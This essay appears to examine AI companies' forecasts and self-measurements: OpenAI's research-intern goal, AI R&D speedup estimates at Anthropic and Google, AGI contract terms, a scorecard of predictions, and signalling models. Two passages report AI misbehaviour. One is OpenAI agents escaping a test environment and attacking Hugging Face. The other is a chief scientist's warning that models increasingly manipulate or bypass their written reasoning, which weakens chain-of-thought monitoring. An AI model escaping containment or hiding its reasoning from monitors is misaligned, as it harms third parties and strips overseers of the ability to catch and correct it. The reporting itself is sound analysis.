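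Task success is closer to what "intern" means. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents did on tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and those may well be the harder and vaguer ones. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, so they probably kept work they expected an agent to do badly.

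At the September conference, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, added a figure for longer work, saying that the models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. If the two figures describe similar tasks, and fewer than half of the successes are unaided, then the overall success rate must be above two thirds. Agents would be finishing most day-long tasks, often with some help, and failing at less than a third. That matches what many people expect of a good intern, though a day is shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

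People at OpenAI still choose what to work on and which results to follow up, and they decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using the research group Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output.

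Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and publishing the result. The criticism is fair, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong. In July, two months before the announcement, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He works for the company too, but he was comparing the model with actual interns and didn't need a special definition. The larger problem is that OpenAI controlled both the definition and the effort it put in, so meeting the target is weaker evidence of foresight than predicting an event outside the company.

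The goal for March 2028 has the same problem. OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Kahn describes the 2028 system as one that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input. Very different systems could fit these descriptions. OpenAI still has time to give the 2028 goal a resolution criterion, which it could do by publishing a set of research problems now, with a pass mark and an outside judge.

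### The chief scientist's warning

OpenAI published a second piece, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), on the same day, three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce them. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

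To monitor its models, OpenAI has relied on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Its developers try not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the models have no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki gave three reasons why this works less well than it did. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning at all. He forecast that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit AI progress, but gave no date.

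He also made a larger forecast in the essay. "Based on internal results", which outsiders cannot see, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. He made the forecast conditional on development continuing along its current path and stressed that he was not recommending that path. A reader could easily miss the distinction between forecast and recommendation, because the companion post presented an automated researcher as OpenAI's aim and gave a date for it.

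Kahn finds the essay's argument circular. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against dangerous AI, which makes more powerful AI the answer to powerful AI. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the dangerous AI may belong to somebody else. If rivals and criminals will have such systems anyway, a company can consistently want better defenses and also want everyone to slow down. A bigger weakness is that Pachocki gives no way to tell when the need for defense outweighs the danger of continuing. He also wrote that concentrating on self-improvement was the only way for OpenAI to remain at the frontier. Chip makers reasoned the same way about Moore's law, and once every firm does, all of them speed up, including those that would prefer not to.

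The warning is more credible than a boast, since admitting that your safety methods are wearing out is not an obvious way to win customers. It is also consistent with the open letter Pachocki signed in July, which asked the US government to pace AI development. Still, the essay also describes OpenAI's internal results as remarkable, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt OpenAI much less than slowing alone. In a short note that day linking to both pieces, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he thought recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

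In the companion post, OpenAI committed to slowing or stopping the development or deployment of systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI decides when that condition holds, but it had recently acted this way. In July its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for about two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

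OpenAI's next restriction shows how little a partial slowdown can achieve. On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other experiments, and the computing power used for other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the combined computing power. OpenAI wrote that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to computing power when new controls apply to it.

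### How Anthropic and Google measured the same thing

Eleven days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its main estimate was that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in his headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, because the word has a technical meaning here.

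The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At the level below AL5, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. None of the measured work reached AL5, but more than 90 percent was at least a collaboration between AI and people.

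Claude judged how much of the work Claude was leading. Using a separate copy as the judge prevents some errors, but both copies may tend to overrate what AI contributed. Anthropic did at least describe its method and scale, and anyone with the same records could repeat the exercise with human raters. It also said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data.

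Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, roughly converts the share of work AI does into an overall speedup. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work so completely that people spend no time on it, and everything else goes at the old pace, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. With *f* at 0.26, the result is about 1.35. This could be too high, because research also depends on computing power and waiting for experiments. But the formula also leaves out the time people save on tasks where AI only helps.

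An outside estimate was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had a small team spend 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, staffing, computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other labs. The team was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

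These numbers can be consistent. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under the assumptions of Amdahl's law, Claude's 26 percent of the work could produce that speedup only if people also did the remaining 74 percent about a third faster. That is believable because more than 90 percent of the work involves close collaboration with AI, but nobody has measured it.

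Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot examine the main evidence for METR's independent conclusion. This is still better than OpenAI's arrangement in September, because METR could see the evidence and disclose that Anthropic had cut it.

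METR's access also revealed differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

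The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it left out the uncertainty in a way that made the company look further from danger. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company raising money wants its AI to look fast, but it has a reason to want a lower number when it reports against its own safety threshold. The sales managers in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook face the same pair of incentives. None of this proves that Anthropic deliberately understated the figure, and in the same season its chief executive was calling for an industry slowdown because AI was speeding up.

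Google DeepMind gave two accounts that are harder to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a model it released in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google added that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Decrypt reported that month that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google credited Argon's unusually high score on its internal index to more computing power and investment.

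Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said that people would keep overseeing it, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

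Both accounts could be true. AI might have become much more useful between Argon and the later models, though six weeks is a short time for that. More likely, the two statements are about different things. Progress in AI tends to take more effort each year, so AI assistance could be a major reason the pace held steady, even if it didn't rise. The News International's article also uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which every large lab now has. IT之家 uses the term for AI that develops the next generation entirely on its own, and OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get all the way to "full RSI" safely.

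The audiences differed too. The October report assessed whether Google's models were approaching dangerous capability levels, so a finding of no acceleration was reassuring. The November interview explained to readers of a financial newspaper why Google was releasing models so fast, and self-improvement is an attractive explanation for that. An updated figure for the internal index, covering the models after Argon, would help settle whether the pace had changed. Until Google publishes one, the October finding deserves more weight because it was supported by measurements, while the interview offered only a qualitative description.

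### What an AGI declaration was worth

On the October 2025 livestream, Altman preferred to set a defined research goal rather than argue about what AGI means. OpenAI could not avoid that argument in its contracts, because it had signed agreements with its largest backer under which reaching AGI would change what each party owned.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under the original terms, Microsoft's licenses covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. The clause protected OpenAI's mission by preventing a commercial partner from taking control of the most powerful system. It also let OpenAI threaten to cut Microsoft off from its newest technology by declaring AGI. The definition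 was loose enough that a sincere board and a worried investor could easily disagree about whether a system met it.

A later agreement reportedly made that much harder. The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents it had obtained, that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI by a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time. Even if all its revenue in early 2026, about $24 billion a year, had been profit, reaching $100 billion would have taken more than four years. Under this test, a system could surpass every scientist and still not count as AGI if it couldn't earn enough. Microsoft benefited considerably from the change, because it would keep its access until OpenAI could at least pay investors their full return.

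In a podcast interview in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that the party that gains from a declaration is a poor judge of it.

Under the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI and Microsoft announced what would follow from a verified declaration, but they did not publish a definition of AGI or name the panel.

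- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those that came after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through a programming interface.

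Press reports put the revenue share at 20 percent. At OpenAI's early 2026 revenue, that comes to about $4.8 billion a year, so each year's delay in verifying AGI would have cost OpenAI roughly that much. Microsoft would have lost less than OpenAI saved, because it held about 27 percent of the restructured company. If it kept that stake, it would indirectly own 27 percent of the savings, and its net loss would be about $3.5 billion a year. That is small compared with the stake itself, which the companies valued at about $135 billion. By then Microsoft could tolerate a declaration of AGI, provided that somebody other than OpenAI confirmed it.

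On the same day, OpenAI agreed to let an outside panel judge whether it had reached AGI but appointed no outside judge for its research intern. Microsoft stood to lose billions if AGI was declared, and it could insist on a panel because it was a party to the contract. Nobody outside OpenAI had money at stake in whether the research intern goal was met. People who might rely on the 2026 and 2028 dates, such as officials and safety researchers, had no contract through which to demand an outside judge.

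In April 2026 the two companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI would now pay the revenue share until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and up to a total cap. The end of the payments no longer depended on AGI, which the companies had spent seven years trying to define. Microsoft's license to the models and products still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

| Terms | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | Value of a declaration to OpenAI | Cost of a declaration to Microsoft |
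| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Full control of its most powerful technology | Loss of access to that technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | The same, but out of reach for years | Small, since investors could expect their full return |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | About $4.8 billion a year at early 2026 revenue, plus control of its research methods | About $3.5 billion a year after counting its stake, plus access to research methods before 2030 |
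| April 2026 | No longer relevant to the revenue share | No saving on the revenue share | No loss of the revenue share |

While Microsoft was removing AGI from its revenue terms, Amazon had reportedly put it into a contract. Press reports in February 2026 identified AGI as the technological milestone that could release Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI under its old clause, so it had reason to resist one. Amazon would have to pay, but it would get shares in a company that had just been recognized as having built AGI, so it might not resist very hard.

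The $35 billion is more than seven times the yearly saving that OpenAI could have expected from Microsoft. It would be a strong reason to declare AGI early if that were the only way to get the money, but a public offering would also release it, and OpenAI has much more control over whether to go public. In September 2026, Altman told CNBC that he had no timeline for going public.

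## How company predictions have turned out, and what a correct one shows

OpenAI set its goal of a research intern by September 2026, worked toward it and judged the result itself. AI companies and their heads have also made predictions that outsiders can check, and most of the dates have now passed. The table lists seven of these predictions, oldest first. The strict verdict is based on what most listeners would have understood the words to mean, and the generous verdict on any narrower meaning the speaker could reasonably claim.

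| Speaker and date | Prediction | Stated confidence | Strict verdict | Generous verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 2023 | In about three years, an hour's talk with an AI will be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person | None | Unsettled | Hit |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | "Probably" | Miss | Miss |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | Revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | None | Hit | Hit |
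| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | "May" | Miss | Hit |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code within three to six months | "I think" | Miss | Hit on some Anthropic teams |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" | Open until spring 2027 | Open until about 2029 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030 | None | Open, but 2026 looks like a miss | Open |

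### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The 90 percent claim has a number and a deadline, September 2025. The twelve-month claim cannot be proved wrong, because of the "may". He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. That week Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as 90 percent of "all the code produced", and a photo caption in the same article left out the "may".

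The forecast missed by a wide margin for the world's code as a whole. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of code in production, meaning software in actual use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the gap is too large for better surveys to close.

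In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 percent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many teams. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes even this. Greenblatt thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. He put the company-wide share at about half of merged code, meaning code that staff add to a shared codebase. The share came closer to 90 percent only if he also counted scripts run only once. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers could not check his number either.

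Greenblatt also estimated how far off Amodei's forecast was. He read "three to six months" as roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which leaves 35 percent for the delay that happened. A forecaster gains one bit over another by giving the actual outcome twice the probability. Greenblatt reckoned that he would have gained slightly more than one bit over Amodei, so he would have put the chance of a delay at somewhat over 70 percent. That is a small loss for Amodei, about as informative as one correct call of a coin toss.

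Anthropic's own figures came later. Before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its production code, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", as Fortune (2026) reported. The official figure for the second quarter was lower, at more than 80 percent of production code, or more than 90 percent by the leadership's estimate if scripts and experiments count. Anthropic's share prospectus then gave a figure of more than 90 percent of all code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had used the number in its headline a week earlier, but as a share of Claude's code rather than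 the company's.

If "code contributions" in the prospectus means roughly what "production code" meant before, Anthropic as a whole passed 90 percent eight to twelve months after Amodei's deadline. Greenblatt had guessed it would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the prediction. The share was above 80 percent at about fourteen months, so his guess was close, and possibly a little early too.

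The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of what AI contributes. If engineers keep writing as much code as they did in 2024, and AI adds enough to multiply the total by *m*, the AI share is 1 − 1/*m*. Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That would make the AI share 87.5 percent even if engineers wrote no less code themselves. For the third quarter, the prospectus gave a multiple of more than 45, which would make the share almost 98 percent. If these two multiples count the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and useful work surely grew by less than that.

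In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber returned to the prediction a year later, expecting to laugh at it. He concluded that AI might well be writing 90 percent of the world's new code by then, but that much of it was software nobody would otherwise have written. In July 2026, METR (2026) tried to convert the volume of code at Anthropic into a gain in researchers' productivity and estimated a gain of about 2.3 to 2.9 times. It warned that even these estimates could be too high, because AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and may speed people up most, more than twentyfold, on code worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

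Amodei's own estimate was far lower. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months before. So within a few months of calling his prediction absolutely true, he believed the gain to his company was too small to matter. He also told Patel that people had misunderstood him, because 90 percent of lines is "a very weak criterion". That is far from AI doing 90 percent of engineers' tasks, and further still from companies needing 90 percent fewer engineers. This is a fair correction, and in March 2025 he had added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. But he had offered the figure in answer to a question about jobs, so listeners had some reason to take it as a forecast about jobs.

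He also misremembered the prediction. He told Benioff that he had predicted 90 percent in six months, when he had said three to six. He told Patel that he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it had been closer to eleven. Both errors made the delay look shorter, but two are too few to show a habit.

### What Musk and Altman expected of 2025

Musk made a more specific prediction in March 2024, when he posted on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". A month later he used the phrase "within two years", which extended the deadline by only a few months. He had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it raised $6 billion in May 2024. His prediction did not come true in 2025, even in mathematics, one of AI's strongest subjects. That July, a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school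 students. That was exactly the cutoff for a gold medal, so every student who won gold scored at least as high. In early 2026 Amodei, who had little reason to play down progress, said of AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across many fields, "We don't have that now."

Altman was more careful. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The "may" makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. Even without it, the part about joining the workforce came true, since at Anthropic alone Claude went from writing a few percent of the code to about half of it within the year.

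The part about output did not come true, or did so only slightly. Amodei's 5 percent is an insider's estimate for a company that was trying harder than almost any other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a randomized trial that METR ran outside the labs, with experienced open-source programmers and tools from early 2025. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. By August 2026, however, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Altman's stronger claim was probably just too early.

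### Money

Revenue forecasts are the easiest to check here because accounting rules define what counts as revenue. While raising money in September 2024, OpenAI showed investors a projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, according to documents obtained by The New York Times. It took in about $13 billion. This is the clearest success in the table, but it is weak evidence of insight into AI. OpenAI knew its subscriber numbers, set its own prices, needed to look only fifteen months ahead and had a reason to choose a number it could beat.

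OpenAI's advertising business barely existed when the company projected that it would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030. *OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin* (Wilkins, 2026) compares these figures with estimates from the market research firm Emarketer. Emarketer expected OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon together to earn less than $1 billion from AI advertising in 2026, and put the whole market for chatbot advertising at $5.4 billion.

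Despite the headline, Wilkins was comparing one forecast with another. Five months of the year remained in July, and Emarketer has no special insight into 2030. If its 2026 figures are roughly right, OpenAI will miss this year's target by at least 60 percent. Missing it would be weak evidence about whether people will buy through chatbots four years from now, but a company that is wrong about the current year deserves less trust about a figure forty times as large.

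### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", a window that closes around the end of next March. Current models meet part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. They have solved famous mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the definition also requires systems that work alone for days or weeks, and in August Claude still did its share of Anthropic's research under human supervision. Amodei told Patel that if such a system existed, "Everyone in Washington would know it." That test is too vague to settle whether the forecast has come true, but nobody is acting as if it has been met.

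The deadline for Amodei's forecast depends on which of his statements is used. At the Council on Foreign Relations, days after Anthropic gave its date, he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that Nobel-level AI would arrive within two, three or perhaps four years, so by March 2029 at the latest. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that his date for powerful AI was a "hunch" and that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. He gave roughly even odds of getting there in one to three years, and 90 percent within ten. The four-year period in the first interview and the three-year period in the second end at almost the same time, but his confidence fell from 70 or 80 percent to about 50.

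In October 2025 Greenblatt had worried that Anthropic would admit only late, or never, that it was wrong about early 2027, rather than revising the forecast during 2026. Amodei's remarks to Patel partly revised it, although a listener would have had to compare two transcripts to notice. Amodei also called the date a hunch, which was a weaker claim than Anthropic had made to the government when it said it expected powerful AI by then.

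In the same interview, Patel agreed that one of Amodei's forecasts had come true. In 2023 Amodei had expected that in about three years people would find it hard to tell an hour's conversation with an AI from one with "a generally well-educated human". Patel found this outcome unsatisfying because he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of office work. Amodei's forecast was about conversation, and Patel had inferred the effect on office work himself. Someone who insisted on a formal test, with an expert trying to identify the AI, might not yet count the forecast as correct.

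### Scorecards and the people who keep them

A scorecard's results depend largely on which predictions it includes and how it tests them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracked twelve predictions in August 2026. It counted five as settled, one correct and four wrong. The wrong ones include Musk's prediction about superhuman AI, Altman's about agents and Amodei's about code.

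The site's opening does not name anyone who runs it. The site had two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its verdicts, and both come from companies with an interest in the result. Musk's company makes Grok, and DeepSeek competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. The site still counts Musk's prediction as a miss.

The site's 20 percent hit rate does not show how accurate AI companies' forecasts are in general, because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims are more likely to fail than ordinary ones. The only correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who bet that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025.

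The site's criteria do not always match the wording of the predictions either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger scored this by counting radiologists in the United States, whose number rose 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether software had become better at reading scans, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for other reasons. Amodei similarly complained that his critics had scored a claim about code as if it were a claim about jobs.

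### Forecasters with less to sell

Comparing company forecasts with those of people who stand to gain less would show how much of the optimism comes from selling. Shane Legg's forecast is the nearest thing to a control from before the boom. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster. At the end of that year he wrote that his estimate was unchanged, and in 2023 he still gave even odds for 2028. He had a stake in the field, having co-founded DeepMind in 2010, but the company was tiny then and his estimate did not change with its finances.

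An even-odds forecast of one event cannot be simply right or wrong. Still, other researchers' forecasts have moved closer to Legg's. Sarma and colleagues report that a large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than the same survey had given a year before. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts did no better than laypeople. Legg's steadiness may therefore reflect good judgement, but so many people have made guesses over the decades that someone was likely to pick a date near the eventual one.

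The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sells neither AI nor shares. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

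The group's forecast is within about a year of Anthropic's date, which suggests that people who aren't raising money can also expect powerful AI soon. But the support isn't fully independent, because the group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, and only that lab could supply the data. The group's best-known work also has 2027 in its title, so its reputation depends partly on that year being right.

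Skeptics can also have an audience to please. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checks the record of Zitron, a publicist and newsletter writer who is one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. Luu first discloses that he holds index funds and a few early-stage investments, does not work at an AI company, and once failed a phone interview with one. He had earlier reviewed the predictions of famous futurists and found them mostly wrong, so he does not favor optimists by habit.

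In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms were forcing AI on people because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15 and 23 percent at Google's parent company, and 17 and 18 percent at Microsoft.

Luu concedes that someone could still insist that Meta is dying but not yet dead. Without a date, that claim is as hard to prove wrong as an optimist's forecast of "a few thousand days". He also objects to Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users when Meta's own reports were available. Luu adds that a forecaster can reason well and be wrong, or reason badly and be right every time, so counting correct predictions cannot replace reading the argument.

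### Why bold claims carry less information

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 economics paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models what a listener can learn from a speaker who wants something. It covers cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing, that the listener cannot check and that bind nobody.

Suppose a company knows a number *t*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that measures how close it is to some capability, with 1 meaning the capability is about to arrive. An investor hears the company's message and chooses a level of investment *y*. The investor wants *y* to equal *t*, while the company wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the company's bias toward more investment. Each side loses the square of the distance between *y* and the level it wants.

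Exact statements cannot stay informative. If the investor believed them, a company with *t* = 0.5 would announce 0.5 + *b*. The investor would learn to subtract *b*, the company would add more, and the numbers would lose their meaning. Vague messages such as "early", "promising" and "close", which each cover a range of *t*, can remain informative. An investor who hears one chooses the middle of its range.

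For this to hold, a company exactly on the border between two ranges must not care which message it sends. Suppose the border is at *a*, the range below it has width *w*, and the range above it has width *v*. The two midpoints are then *a* − *w*/2 and *a* + *v*/2. The company's ideal, *a* + *b*, lies halfway between them only if *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

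With *b* = 1/20, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. If the first range has width *w*, three ranges fill the line when *w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1, so *w* is about 0.13. "Early" then covers 0 to 0.13, "promising" covers 0.13 to 0.47, and "close" covers 0.47 to 1. Four ranges would not fit, because the increases alone would add up to 1.2. With *b* = 1/4, each range would be 1 wider than the last, so not even two would fit and the investor would learn nothing.

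A company at 0.10 wants an investment of 0.15. If it calls itself "early", it gets 0.07. If it exaggerates and says "promising", it gets 0.30, which is further from what it wants. It tells the truth because the messages are too coarse to allow a small exaggeration.

The modest message is more informative than the bold one. "Early" places the company within a range of 0.13, while "close" leaves a range of 0.53, four times as wide. A company that is nearly there and one that is halfway there both say "close". By the same reasoning, Amodei's remark that coding models added 15 to 20 percent to Anthropic's speed deserves more weight than his date for powerful AI, because someone exaggerating is unlikely to have picked 15 percent. The bold date is hard to interpret, though it may still be right. Biased talk can also still be useful in the model. With *b* = 1/20, the three messages remove about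 four fifths of the investor's average squared error.

The model assumes that the investor knows the size of the bias, hears the company once and can never check what it says. AI companies speak every week, and investors can later check some of what they say, which should restrain them. The model also allows an outcome in which the investor ignores everything the company says, so the company has no reason to say anything meaningful.

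Companies also talk to several audiences. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989) showed that a speaker can be more credible in public than in private when it is tempted to mislead two audiences in opposite directions. A company that wants investors to think its AI is progressing quickly and regulators to think it is progressing slowly has less to gain from distorting a single public forecast, because what helps with one audience hurts with the other. This restraint weakens if the company can tell each audience something different, as when investors read its interviews and regulators read its safety reports.

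### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener's action does not change *t*, but the actions of investors and engineers can. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their examples include a bank that predicts a borrower will default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction stable if it is the best one for the world that it brings about. A different prediction could still have been better, because it would have brought about a different world.

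Let *F* be the probability that a company publicly gives to reaching some milestone by a certain date. Suppose the true chance is 0.2 if nobody believes in the milestone, and that the forecast attracts money and staff, which raise the chance to 0.2 + 0.5*F*. The forecast is accurate when *F* = 0.2 + 0.5*F*, which gives *F* = 0.4, and half of that chance comes from the forecast's own effect. A forecaster who started at 0.2 and kept correcting would move to 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375, and approach 0.4.

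If a company made many such forecasts, the milestones would arrive 40 percent of the time and its record would look perfect. An astronomer who gave 40 percent to events that nobody can influence would have the same record, so a reader could not tell the two apart by their scores.

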